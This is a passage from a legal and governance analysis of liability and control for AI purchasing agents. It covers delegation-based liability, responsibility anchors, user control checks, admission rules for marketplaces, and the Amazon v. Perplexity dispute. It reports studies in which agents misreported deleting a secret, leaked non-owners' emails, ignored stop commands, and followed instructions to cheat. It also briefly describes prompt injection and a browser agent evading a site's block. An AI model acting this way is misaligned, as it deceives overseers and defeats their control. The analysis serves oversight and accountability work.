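3. The algorithm acts wrongfully in a way that a programmer could not foresee or explain.
4. Its action breaches a duty of care in contract or in tort, the law of civil wrongs.
5. The claimant can prove that the action caused the damage.

If all five hold, the user alone is liable as principal and must compensate financial losses as ordinary contract and tort law would require. Beckers and Teubner call this party the "user/operator", meaning whoever delegates the task. An operator in the usual sense is therefore not liable under this rule unless it also delegated the task.

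Vicarious liability normally requires the wrongdoer to be a legal person. Beckers and Teubner would therefore give these algorithms a limited legal capacity, enough to make contracts that bind the principal and to breach the principal's duties. Unlike Solum's trustee, the algorithm would not pay for anything itself. García-Micó, who reviewed their book *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence* (2022), explains that they need this step because they describe algorithms as "nothing but streams of information". The step may be an unnecessary complication, since a statute could make users answer for an algorithm's conduct as they would for an employee's, without giving the algorithm any legal status.

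### The robo-adviser, the journalists and the flash crash

Beckers and Teubner test the scheme on three cases in which, they argue, current law would leave the victims without compensation.

In the robo-advice case, a Hong Kong investor named Li sued an investment broker, Costa, for $23 million. A computer called K1 was supposed to search online sources for signs of investors' mood and predict the prices of US stock futures. It did well in simulations but regularly lost money in real trading, including more than $20 million on a single day in February 2018, after a stop-loss order (an order to sell once the price falls to a set level). Under current law, Li would recover nothing if Costa had met all the duties of a broker. Under principal-agent liability, Costa answers for K1's breaches because Costa had taken on the management of Li's portfolio and delegated the work to K1.

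The broker delegated the trading to K1, not the customer whose money was being traded. If the design firm had hired a purchasing service that promised to buy chairs and used an agent to do it, the service would be in Costa's position. Beckers and Teubner weaken their analysis by assuming that the stop-loss order was wrongful. A court would have to decide that, since even a careful trade can lose money.

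Beckers and Teubner's journalism case is partly fictional and draws on the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore finance. Journalists use software to mark, sort and select files from an enormous collection, and the resulting story accuses people who did nothing wrong. The software worked as programmed and the journalists checked its findings diligently, so there is no single wrongful act by either. Beckers and Teubner therefore attribute the false accusation to the association as a whole. The victims can then sue whoever is at its centre, either the news organisation or the software producer, and that party can recover shares from the others according to how much each controlled and gained.

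In the flash crash of 2010, US stock prices suddenly collapsed. American authorities pursued one trader for "spoofing", or placing false orders to mislead others. Investigators found that spoofing had triggered the crash, but much of the damage seems to have come from other firms' high-speed trading algorithms, which were programmed in similar ways and reinforced one another's actions. Beckers and Teubner consider it futile to look for one responsible party here, and propose a fund that traders and producers of trading algorithms would pay into. The fund would compensate only losses that involved a breach of law, because prices also fall for ordinary reasons.

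Their conclusion goes a little too far on the facts they give. They say elsewhere that a case belongs under another regime if human involvement can be identified, and here a human cheated. The trader could answer for the losses that his false orders caused directly, while the fund covered the losses that the other algorithms added. His share would be hard to measure, but that is no reason to excuse him from it.

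### Why the user bears the risk of delegation

Beckers and Teubner place the risk on the user because the user chose to delegate the task and so accepted that the algorithm would make its own decisions. The design firm could have sent an employee or ordered the chairs itself. It used an agent because an agent can decide without asking, and that is also why the agent was able to order 200 chairs.

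Critics complain that this unfairly makes the user bear every risk. Some would instead make the principal the manufacturer, or the company that supplies updates and other background services. Beckers and Teubner reply that the parties create different risks and that each should bear its own. The user bears the risk of delegating, and the manufacturer remains liable for mistakes in programming, manufacturing and monitoring the algorithm. Their claim that the user is "exclusively" liable covers only the risk of delegating.

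This answers the complaint that the user pays for everything, but not the complaint that some users cannot afford or manage even their own share. A company that saves a buyer's salary by using an agent can budget for an occasional mistake. A pensioner who asks an agent to find cheaper insurance has also delegated a task, but is far less able to judge the agent or pay for its errors. The argument from choice is therefore strongest for businesses, and a rule for consumers might need a cap on liability or compulsory insurance.

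Tying liability to delegation rather than control removes the perverse incentive that Oliver describes, because a user who stops watching an agent has still delegated the task and is still liable. Whether it is fair to hold users liable for agents they cannot control is a separate question, and the answer depends on the means of control they have.

### A decision procedure

The three regimes can be turned into questions for anyone who has to assign responsibility after an incident:

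1. **Can anyone identify one agent's decision as the source of the harm?** If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
2. **Did a person or organisation delegate the task in which the agent made that decision?** If so, that party answers. If the agent represents no user, the host answers instead.
3. **Can anyone separate what the people did from what the machines did?** If not, the members of the human-machine association answer together. If so, people answer for their own faults, and an industry fund covers harm that arose only because many agents affected one another.

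Victims can still bring claims for negligence or defective products at any stage. The procedure identifies who should answer for the agent when those claims fail or when victims cannot yet tell whether they would succeed.

The marketplace's records show that one agent placed the order for 200 chairs. The design firm delegated the purchase, and its written instruction for 20 chairs distinguishes its contribution from the agent's. The supplier should therefore approach the firm. Whether the firm must pay the full €28,000 depends on contract law, because a party can answer for an order and still have grounds to cancel it.

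If the seller's records trace the enquiries that caused the outage to the agent, the firm is answerable for that harm too, because the agent sent them while comparing offers, which was part of its task. It makes no difference that the firm never mentioned enquiries. But Beckers and Teubner's third condition could change the result. If the operator's engineers knew that the agent tended to flood small websites, a programmer could have foreseen the harm, and the claim shifts towards the operator or the developer. The small seller cannot find this out before claiming. Letting the seller claim from the firm first would be more practical, and the firm, which has a contract with the operator, could then recover the money from whoever was at fault. This would also reconcile Beckers and Teubner with Kolt, since the seller could find someone to claim from and the cost could still fall on the party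 best able to prevent the next outage.

The result is different in the earlier case of 500 agents whose individually harmless enquiries together take the site offline. Nobody can single out one agent's decision, and no human and machine made a joint decision, so the claim goes to the fund. But the fund pays only for a breach of duty, and it is possible that none of the 500 agents broke a rule. Unless the marketplace or the law limits the total traffic that agents may send to one site, the small seller could go through the whole procedure and receive nothing.

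The rule for hybrids also has a gap. Suppose an employee of the firm and the agent had revised the order together, and nobody could tell where the extra zero came from. This hardly matters to the supplier, because both were working for the firm. Under the regime for hybrids, however, liability falls first on the producer of the software, so a user could improve its position by mixing human and machine work until nobody can separate them. To prevent this, question 3 should apply only where the people and the machines belong to different parties.

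### A named person for every remaining risk

The procedure starts after something has gone wrong, but a 2026 proposal by Wang and Liu would partly settle who is responsible beforehand. Every software change would have at least one "responsibility anchor", a person or an official role with formal authority to accept or reject the risk that remains after testing, and an agent could not be the anchor.

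Suppose the operator plans an update that lets its purchasing agents send many enquiries at once. Tests show that some small websites slow down. Somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable, and under this proposal everyone knows in advance who it is. If a change affects several areas with independent authority, such as purchasing and network traffic, all of their anchors must agree:

the organisation accepts change *x* only if every anchor in *K* accepts *x*,

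where *K* is the set of anchors whose consent the change requires. Wang and Liu separate two ways in which this can fail. If the head of network traffic has not yet agreed, the change is merely pending. If nobody holds authority over network traffic at all, the change is not even eligible for acceptance, however many other people approve it.

Job titles are poor evidence of who the anchor is. Wang and Liu would compare the organisation's formal rules, the permissions in its software and what people do in practice. For example, an administrator may be able to release an update but have no authority to accept its risks. If these kinds of evidence conflict, there is no valid anchor until somebody resolves it.

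Wang and Liu present this as an untested theory about changes to software, so applying it to everything an agent does goes beyond what they proposed. Others have made similar proposals for agents in use. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) calls for a designated human owner for every AI identity in an organisation. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) assigns ownership by department, so an agent may check an invoice, but the finance department remains responsible for paying it. Both say that the assignment must be real. *The Integrator Advantage* describes a reviewer without time, evidence or the authority to say no as "formally responsible but practically powerless". *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) likewise treats a sign-off as meaningful only if the signer can exercise control.

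*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) takes a more mathematical approach to the same worry, that some responsibility will belong to nobody. For every harmful event, it requires the shares of responsibility to add up to one:

sum of the individual parties' shares + institutional share = 1.

If a court assigned 50% of the responsibility for the outage to the design firm and 30% to the operator, the remaining 20%, or €8,000, would fall to an institution such as the marketplace or a fund. The equation ensures that the shares cover the whole loss, but it provides no method for setting the percentages, which the parties would argue about.

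An anchor mainly helps people inside an organisation, and outsiders who need someone to question. It does not replace the rule on liability. The operator's head of network traffic would not personally owe the small seller €40,000. When she accepts the risk of an outage, she does so only for the operator. The seller never agreed to that risk and keeps whatever claim it had.

### Agents that hire other agents

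Deciding who answers for an agent becomes harder when the purchasing agent passes part of its work to another agent. Suppose it uses a price-comparison agent that a different company runs, and that agent floods the small seller's site.

Kolt explains that under long-standing common law, a human agent may appoint a subagent only if the agent reasonably believes the principal consents, or if an emergency arises and the agent cannot reach the principal. The agent is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. A software purchasing agent cannot be responsible to anybody, so it cannot fill this role. It is also unclear whether a subagent should report to the agent that appointed it or to the human principal, who knows much less about what the subagent is doing.

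A subagent can know much more than whoever gave it the task. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) lists information that may be available only to the subagent, such as the text it is working from, its intermediate results and its reasoning. The subagent may also report selectively, so the design firm might learn that the comparison is finished but not that it took 10,000 enquiries.

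Gabison and Xian suggest how negligence law could apply when agents select other agents. A person who picks an unsuitable agent could face a claim of negligent selection. If that agent then picks others, the claim is more likely to be that the person failed to supervise it. Both claims are against a human or a company, but they require proof of carelessness, and a company may have had no reason to expect its agent to hire others.

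Beckers and Teubner framed principal-agent liability for one principal and one algorithm, but applying question 2 of the procedure at every link extends their reasoning to a chain. The design firm delegated the purchase. The company behind the price-comparison agent agreed to compare prices and delegated that work to its own agent, much as Costa did with K1. Both the firm and the company therefore accepted a risk of delegation. The small seller could claim from either, most likely the one it can identify, and the two could divide the cost. Here too, as Wang and Liu warn, the graph of who delegated work to whom differs from the graph of who accepts the risk, so an organisation needs to record both.

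Sometimes the task does not come from the user. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a case in which an agent carried out a request from someone other than its owner. The paper leaves open whether the fault lies with the person who made the request, the agent, the developers of the framework that gave it unrestricted access to a computer, or the company that trained the model. Under the procedure, the person who made the request delegated the task and should answer for it. If that person cannot be found, the owner is a better fallback than the victim, because the owner put the agent where strangers could give it orders. A marketplace could also forbid agents to take instructions from, or pass work to, anyone whose responsible company it cannot identify.

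## Checking that the user can control the agent

The design firm answers for its agent because it delegated the purchase. This is fair only if the firm had some influence over what the agent did, and it prevents harm only if the firm can use that influence. Before handing over a task, the firm can check five conditions:

1. It knows what the agent may do.
2. It can limit what the agent does.
3. It can see what the agent is doing.
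4. It can stop the agent in time.
5. It is the only party whose orders the agent takes.

These conditions follow from Porter and colleagues' requirements for moral responsibility. A firm that knows and sees what its agent does can foresee harm, and a firm that can limit, stop and command the agent could have acted otherwise. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that users often wrongly assume these conditions hold.

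### What users know about their agents

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents such as Claude Code, and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0% believed they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain their answers, described their understanding as partial or absent. Most survey respondents (62.6%) also sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. The percentages are rough because the researchers recruited through contacts and social media, but employees of a design firm are unlikely to understand their agents better than programmers do.

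The first condition doesn't require the firm to understand the model. IMDA separates an agent's "action-space", the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy in choosing among them. The firm can learn the action-space from a list of tools and accounts, even if it cannot predict what the agent will choose. The list is less useful for an agent that operates a web browser directly, because it can do nearly everything a person could do in the browser.

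### Approval requests

A common way to limit an agent is to make it ask before it acts. An employee can then refuse an order for 200 chairs, but only if they read the request.

Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. The researchers also cite a finding that Claude Code's users approve 93% of its requests, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that people who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention. A high approval rate may only mean that most requests are sensible, so a better test of care is whether people refuse the bad ones.

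In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) ran such a test with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Their task required 11 of these, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One of three groups had to allow or deny every action. It approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40.3%), even though each request described the action in plain language. Its members spent about eight seconds per decision.

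Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. Nobody was spending real money, and a traveller might welcome an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of this group approved. But about a third also approved the lounge pass, and a similar share let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet.

Another group wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing whether the assistant could act freely, had to ask, or could never act in each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with about 60% for the group that decided everything case by case. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests the assistant sent them. The reason for the difference between the two groups is uncertain, because the designs differed in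 several ways and Yan added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended. Participants in all three groups said they had a lot of control, so feeling in control is poor evidence that a user has control.

Sometimes users can't tell what they are approving, even when they read an agent's request carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of how agents handled computer files and counts user review as a factor in 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For instance, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves any code inside the script.

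The small seller's outage poses a similar problem, because each enquiry looks harmless and the damage comes from all of them together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that would suit this case better than an ordinary one, because it links each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined effect.

### Limits that the software enforces

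The design firm limited its agent only through instructions. Yan recalls a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming, and carried on after she told it to stop. Her instruction was text for the model to interpret, and no other part of the system enforced it.

IMDA's revised framework of May 2026 therefore recommends building limits into the system around the model, especially for riskier actions. The organisation removes the agent's access to a tool, or caps how often the agent can use it, instead of telling the agent not to use it. The firm could give its agent a payment account that rejects any payment above €3,000, or write that limit into the agent's delegation credential.

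Software can enforce a rule only as well as the rule defines what is forbidden. Yan also built a program that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories, such as spending or deleting, so that software can apply the user's rules to them. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools in a blocked category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. A limit in euros or in enquiries per minute is safer, because the software only has to compare two numbers.

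### Seeing and stopping the agent

Among the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and 52.3% said they checked the result at the end. Checking at the end often suits programmers, because they can restore an earlier version of a file, but it would not have helped the small seller, who could not recover the lost sales.

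Users also need a source of information other than the agent, as *Agents of Chaos* illustrates. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to make six agents fail in a live laboratory. The agents had their own virtual machines and email accounts, shared chat servers with people, and had unrestricted use of their tools. One researcher gave an agent called Ash a fictional password to keep secret, then pressed Ash to delete the email that mentioned the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it reset its email program instead. This cut off its own access to the mailbox, and Ash reported that the secret was gone. Its owner checked the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there.

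Stopping the agent in time is harder than seeing what it does. If the purchasing agent sends 50 enquiries a second and an employee needs two minutes to notice and press a stop button, the small seller will have received 6,000 enquiries by then. At that speed the stop has to be automatic, with a person deciding only whether the agent may resume. The stop must also cut off the agent's access, since the agent in the researcher's inbox ignored a verbal command to stop. IMDA adds that when an agent needs approval and no supervisor can be reached, its actions should fail by default.

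### Orders from other people

The twenty researchers also tested whether agents obeyed people who did not own them. One researcher pressed Ash for a list of recent emails by claiming that time was running out. Ash handed over a file of 124 records, mostly about other people's messages, and later the full text of nine unrelated emails. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a social security number contained in an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis disclosed the number along with bank and medical details.

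The agents generally complied with requests unless they looked openly harmful, even when complying did nothing for the owner. One agent did refuse a stranger's request to arrange a meeting with its owner, but it revealed the owner's private email address in the process.

These results show that such failures happen but not how often, because the researchers were looking for single counterexamples and gave the agents far more access than a cautious firm would. *Agents of Chaos* also leaves open who is responsible for these disclosures. The owner's responsibility depends on what the owner could have changed. An owner who could have blocked messages from strangers but did not bother has a weaker excuse than one whose agent offered no such setting.

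A shopping agent reads text written by strangers, and a seller could hide an instruction in a product description telling any agent that reads it to order ten times the quantity. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and IMDA warns that access to outside websites makes an agent more vulnerable to it. The firm cannot control what sellers write, but it can require a limit on what the agent can order that applies whatever the agent has read.

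### An operator with interests of its own

The operator is the party most able to redirect the agent, since it writes the standing instructions and chooses the tools. Suppose the operator earns a commission from certain suppliers and sets the agent to favour them. The agent buys 20 chairs from one of these suppliers at €140 each, although another seller offers the same chair for €125. The firm overpays by €300, but the €2,800 total is within budget, so the purchase breaks no limit and an approval request would look normal.

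A human buyer who secretly took such commissions would breach the duty of loyalty under agency law. Software owes no duties, so the user depends on the operator's honesty and on whatever the law or the contract requires of the operator. Companies already use software to steer people in the companies' interest. For example, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports that ride-sharing algorithms have urged drivers to relocate to create artificial price surges. That example concerns drivers; for users of purchasing agents, steering is so far more a plausible risk than a documented one.

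IMDA lists biased vendor selection among the harms agents can cause, and advises organisations to demand disclosures about the capabilities and data handling of agents they obtain from outside. The firm should also ask about commissions. It can check the answer by repeating a sample of purchases by hand, or with another company's agent, and comparing prices.

### The moral crumple zone

If users have this little control, holding them responsible may simply shield everyone else. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, even if they had little control over the system, and this protects the technology and the companies behind it. One of her cases is the 2009 Air France crash, in which the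 autopilot switched itself off and left the pilots with a confusing emergency, for which they then received much of the blame.

An employee of the design firm could end up in the same position. After approving fifty routine requests, she might take only eight seconds to approve the order for 200 chairs. The operator could then cite her click as proof that a human was in charge, although the operator chose how many requests she saw and what information they included.

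The argument against excusing users who lacked control is that they still chose whether and how to delegate. Excusing them would bring back the perverse incentive that Oliver describes, because users could ask for results and avoid finding out how the agent obtains them.

Experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest that this temptation is real. Participants privately observed ten die rolls and earned between one and six US cents for each, depending on the number they reported. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others had a machine do it. In a first experiment with 597 people, and a second with 801 in which delegation was optional, the proportion who stayed honest depended heavily on how they gave their instructions:

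| Method of reporting | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reporting the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Writing an exact rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Cheating was most common where people did not have to ask for it explicitly. Most users give agents written instructions, however, and cheating was less common there. When 390 people wrote instructions for human and machine agents, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. Three of the four language models followed 98% of the instructions to cheat fully, and the fourth followed 79%. Human agents mostly refused, although refusing cost them money. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave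 differently. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the user's own message, was the most effective safeguard.

A business that has lost its human buyers has therefore lost people who might have refused a dishonest order. This strengthens the case for making users answer for what they ask agents to do. But Köbis and colleagues did not vary who was liable, so their experiments show the temptation, but not that liability would remove it.

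Letting the small seller claim from the firm first also reconciles the worry about crumple zones with the reply to it. The firm must then be able to recover the money from the operator to the extent that the operator left it without control. Liability still discourages careless delegation, but the firm does not permanently bear the cost of someone else's design. The operator's contract has to allow the firm's claim, however, and a consumer is in a poor position to negotiate that term. The same reasoning protects the employee inside the firm, whose manager should ask how many requests she had to review before asking why she missed one.

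### What Singapore's framework asks

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, launched in January 2026, advises organisations that deploy agents on many of these concerns. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

Under the official text, organisations should give each agent only the tools and data it needs for its task, and prepare ways to take it offline. They should require human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and may let users add their own thresholds, such as for purchases above a certain amount. Requests for approval should be short and clear. Organisations should also divide responsibilities among their leaders, product teams, cybersecurity staff and users, and use contracts to settle obligations with outside suppliers.

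End users also have duties, including using agents responsibly, attending required training, following usage policies and reporting faults promptly. In return, the organisation should tell them what the agent can do, how it uses their data, what they must check themselves and which person to contact if it malfunctions. Employees who use agents in their work should also learn about common failures, such as agents getting stuck in loops after an error. In the chair purchase, the end users are the design firm's purchasing staff, and the firm cannot expect them to catch errors it never taught them to recognise.

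IMDA concedes that people cannot continuously watch everything agents do at scale, and tells organisations to audit whether human oversight works. The May revision suggests measuring how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. A low rejection rate or very short response times may mean that people are approving actions without looking, or that the agent makes few mistakes. The firm could tell the difference by occasionally inserting a deliberately wrong order, say for 200 chairs, and recording whether anyone rejects it.

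### A checklist for the design firm

The firm can test all five conditions before giving its agent real money, and repeat the tests whenever the operator updates the agent:

| Condition | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The firm knows what the agent may do | Obtain a list of the agent's tools, accounts and permissions | The agent does something that nobody at the firm knew was possible |
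| The firm can limit it | Attempt a dummy order for €3,001 and exceed the cap on enquiries | The order or the extra enquiries go through |
| The firm can see what it is doing | Compare the agent's report with the marketplace's live records | The two disagree, or staff first learn of an order from the invoice |
| The firm can stop it in time | Cut off its access in the middle of a task and time the result | It keeps acting, or could do serious damage before anyone reacts |
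| The agent takes orders only from the firm | Send it an instruction from an outside account, and repeat some purchases independently | It obeys the outsider, or keeps choosing dearer chairs from the operator's partners |

If a test fails, the firm can ask the operator for a fix, narrow the task or send a human buyer instead.

In the chair purchase, only the wording of the instruction could have stopped the agent from placing a €28,000 order. A dummy order would have revealed this, so the firm has little ground to complain about being held responsible for the 200 chairs. The outage is a harder case because, if the operator offered no cap on enquiries and no live count, the firm could neither limit nor monitor them. It could still have chosen another agent, or restricted this one to the marketplace's own listings instead of sellers' websites. The small seller can therefore still hold the firm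 to account, but the firm has a much stronger case for recovering the €40,000 from the operator than for recovering the cost of the chairs.

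## Deciding which agents may enter

The checks in the previous section protect the design firm. The marketplace and the small seller cannot choose which agent the firm uses, and without rules of their own they must deal with any agent that arrives. A host can set an admission rule, which is a condition that an agent or its user must meet before the agent may enter. In some fields a regulator sets the rule instead.

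### Four degrees of openness

Early research on societies of software agents sorted them into four classes by who can join. An open society has no restrictions, and a closed society admits no outside agents. A semi-open society admits any agent that meets stated conditions or promises to meet them. In a semi-closed society, anyone may have an agent, but only of a predefined type.

| Class | Who checks what at the gate | Example |
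|---|---|---|
| Open | Nobody checks anything | The small seller's public website, which answers every request |
| Semi-open | The host checks the agent or its user against published conditions, or records a promise to keep them | A marketplace that admits outside agents whose users accept its terms |
| Semi-closed | The host supplies the agents, so it only has to check the users and their instructions | A marketplace where the firm fills in a form and the marketplace's own agent does the buying |
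| Closed | The owner selects every agent and turns all others away | The design firm's internal stock system |

Open societies are flexible because an agent with a new ability can join without permission. A faulty agent can join just as easily, so closed societies are more stable and easier to trust. The two intermediate classes are meant to combine some of the benefits of both. If the marketplace supplied the purchasing agent, it could build in a limit of one enquiry per second. But the firm could no longer choose its agent, and the marketplace might steer purchases towards sellers that pay commission.

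Openness also affects who can control how agents behave. The owner of a closed system can enforce its own rules, while an open system depends on the people who build and own the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about agents built on language models in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government. They distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. At each step, the organisation that deploys the agent can apply fewer of the controls itself.

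### Six admission rules and their costs

Most marketplaces that want outside agents will be semi-open, and so have to choose their conditions. Here are six, roughly in order of the burden they place on an honest user:

| Rule | Purpose | Main cost | Who is shut out | How people evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare that the visitor is an agent | The host can apply limits meant for software | The host may block agents that declare themselves | Agents with no means of declaring | Disguise the agent as an ordinary browser |
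| Name an answerable user | Victims have someone to question | Loss of privacy | People who need anonymity | Give a false name or use another's account |
| Register the agent | The host can warn the operator and find other agents with the same fault | Paperwork at every host | Occasional users and small operators | Register one agent and run another |
| Pass a test | The host finds some faults before they do harm | A test site, and new tests after updates | Small developers | Tune the agent to the test, or change it later |
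| Pay a deposit or show insurance | Victims have a source of money | Tied-up cash or premiums | Users with little money | Pay the minimum and take much larger risks |
| Obtain prior approval | A person judges what the agent is for | Delay and staff time | Newcomers, and perhaps the host's rivals | Get approval for a harmless task, then do another |

It is technically easy for an agent to declare itself. A browser sends each website a "user-agent string", a line of text that names the software, and an agent can put its own name there or just as easily copy the line that Google Chrome sends. Staufer and colleagues found that most agent products have no documented practice of disclosing what they are. Their developers have little reason to start if hosts respond by blocking declared agents, and a marketplace that blocks all of them will be left with only undeclared ones.

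Identifying an agent is less useful to a marketplace if it learns only the operator's name and not the user's. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written on Amazon's behalf to the AI company Perplexity, describes a 2024 service that bought goods for Perplexity's customers through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon knew whose accounts they were but not who wanted the goods, and it complained that customers might have trouble returning their purchases. A marketplace should therefore ask who both the user and the operator are, and it needs a way to verify the answers (see the next section).

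Registration is most useful when a fault affects many agents at once. If an update makes one purchasing agent flood websites, the marketplace can pause every agent that runs the same version. But an agent that compares offers at 200 shops might need 200 registrations, unless the shops share a register. Limits should also apply to each user, because if they apply only to each agent, people have a reason to register ten agents when they need only one.

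Testing has a statistical problem. Suppose an agent gets the quantity wrong once in every 1,000 purchases. The chance that 100 test purchases reveal the fault is

1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup> ≈ 10%,

and the marketplace would need about 3,000 tests to raise the chance to 95%. Even this assumes that test purchases resemble real ones. Tests are better at exposing a missing control, since one dummy order for 200 chairs is enough to show that nothing blocks it.

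Deposits favour wealthier applicants, since a flat €5,000 is trivial for a furniture chain but could exceed a café's entire budget for chairs. Prior approval is the most flexible of the six, because a person can ask why a price-comparison agent needs permission to send messages. It also gives the host the most room to reject a competitor and claim that the reason was safety.

All six rules burden honest users most, because an agent that passes for a human visitor avoids them all. A host therefore also needs to cap the requests each visitor can make, human or not. Someone determined can still evade the cap by spreading requests over many addresses, but the design firm's agent was just badly configured, and an ordinary cap would probably have stopped it.

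### Trading programs on stock exchanges

Trading programs place orders faster than anyone can review them, and US regulators have responded by making licensed firms control access to exchanges. Under Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, a broker with direct access to an exchange must establish, document and maintain risk controls and supervisory procedures. This duty also covers brokers that let customers use their access (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, 2010).

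A hedge fund's program can thus reach the exchange under a broker's identifier, but the broker's controls must first check each order and block any that exceeds preset credit or capital limits or looks like a mistake. The rule is meant to protect more than the broker. *Market Access*, guidance from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, lists the finances of other market participants and the stability of the financial system among the things at risk. FINRA adds that the rule has in effect ended "naked" access, in which customers' orders reached the exchange without passing through the broker's controls.

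According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, a broker may contract out specific controls under this duty to a client only if the client is itself a broker-dealer, is better placed to apply them and is not trading for its own account. Individuals have obligations too. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes an annual certification by the chief executive, based on periodic tests of the controls. This role is close to what Wang and Liu call a responsibility anchor. The FINRA document also refers to a separate rule that requires people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms to register.

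The European Union's main law on securities trading, known as MiFID II, puts duties on both trading firms and trading venues. A firm that trades by algorithm must notify its own regulator and the venue's regulator, and it remains responsible for clients who trade through its access. The venue must be able to identify which orders came from an algorithm, which algorithm was used and who initiated the orders. It must also limit the ratio of unexecuted orders to completed trades, be able to slow the flow of orders when its systems approach capacity, and require its members to test their algorithms.

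In the chair purchase, the operator would take the broker's place. The operator's software would store the firm's €3,000 limit and reject the €28,000 order before the supplier saw it, regardless of the model's output. The European limit on unexecuted orders suits cases like the outage, since an agent that sends thousands of enquiries to make one purchase resembles a trading program that places and cancels thousands of orders to make one trade.

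The comparison is weaker on the open web. Traders can reach a stock exchange only through its members, whereas an agent on the firm's own computer can visit any public website without an intermediary. Securities orders are standardised, so a broker's software can check them by comparing numbers. A purchasing agent may also negotiate a return or accept a seller's terms, where mistakes are harder to detect automatically. A broker can spread the cost of compliance over a great many trades, while the same controls could cost more than the profit on 20 chairs. The model therefore fits large operators and large orders best.

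### Bots on Wikipedia

The English-language Wikipedia admits bots, programs that edit pages automatically, through public review rather than licences or deposits. Anyone who wants to run one normally has to describe its task in a public request. Other editors can object, and volunteers in the Bot Approvals Group usually ask for a short trial before they decide. An approved bot edits from its own account, which must identify the operator's account, and the operator is responsible for the bot's edits. Approval covers only the task in the request. If the bot malfunctions or starts doing something else, an administrator can block it.

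The operator can remain pseudonymous, as other Wikipedia editors can. This is enough because the community mainly needs the operator to explain an error, repair it and stop the bot. But the small seller needs €40,000, which it can't collect from a pseudonymous operator unless somebody knows who the operator is.

Several features would transfer well to the chair marketplace: a visible operator, permission for a stated task, a trial and a quick way to block the agent. A new purchasing agent could start with ten small orders. But a trial is a better test of a typical Wikipedia bot, which follows fixed rules, than of an agent that may choose different steps next time. Editors can also undo a bad edit easily, but the small seller can't recover its lost afternoon of trading. Volunteers can discuss bot requests one by one, but a marketplace with 50,000 users can't review every user's agent that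 way. It could approve each operator's product once and ask users only for their names and limits.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In both precedents, the people who run the agents accept that somebody may control entry. Amazon and Perplexity are in court because they disagree about whether anybody may do so.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, while the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. By Kaba's account, Amazon asked Perplexity in August 2025 to make the assistant identify itself, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then installed a block, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it. Kaba also accuses Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome.

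Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's assistant out of Amazon's store until the case was decided. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

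On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the reasoning:

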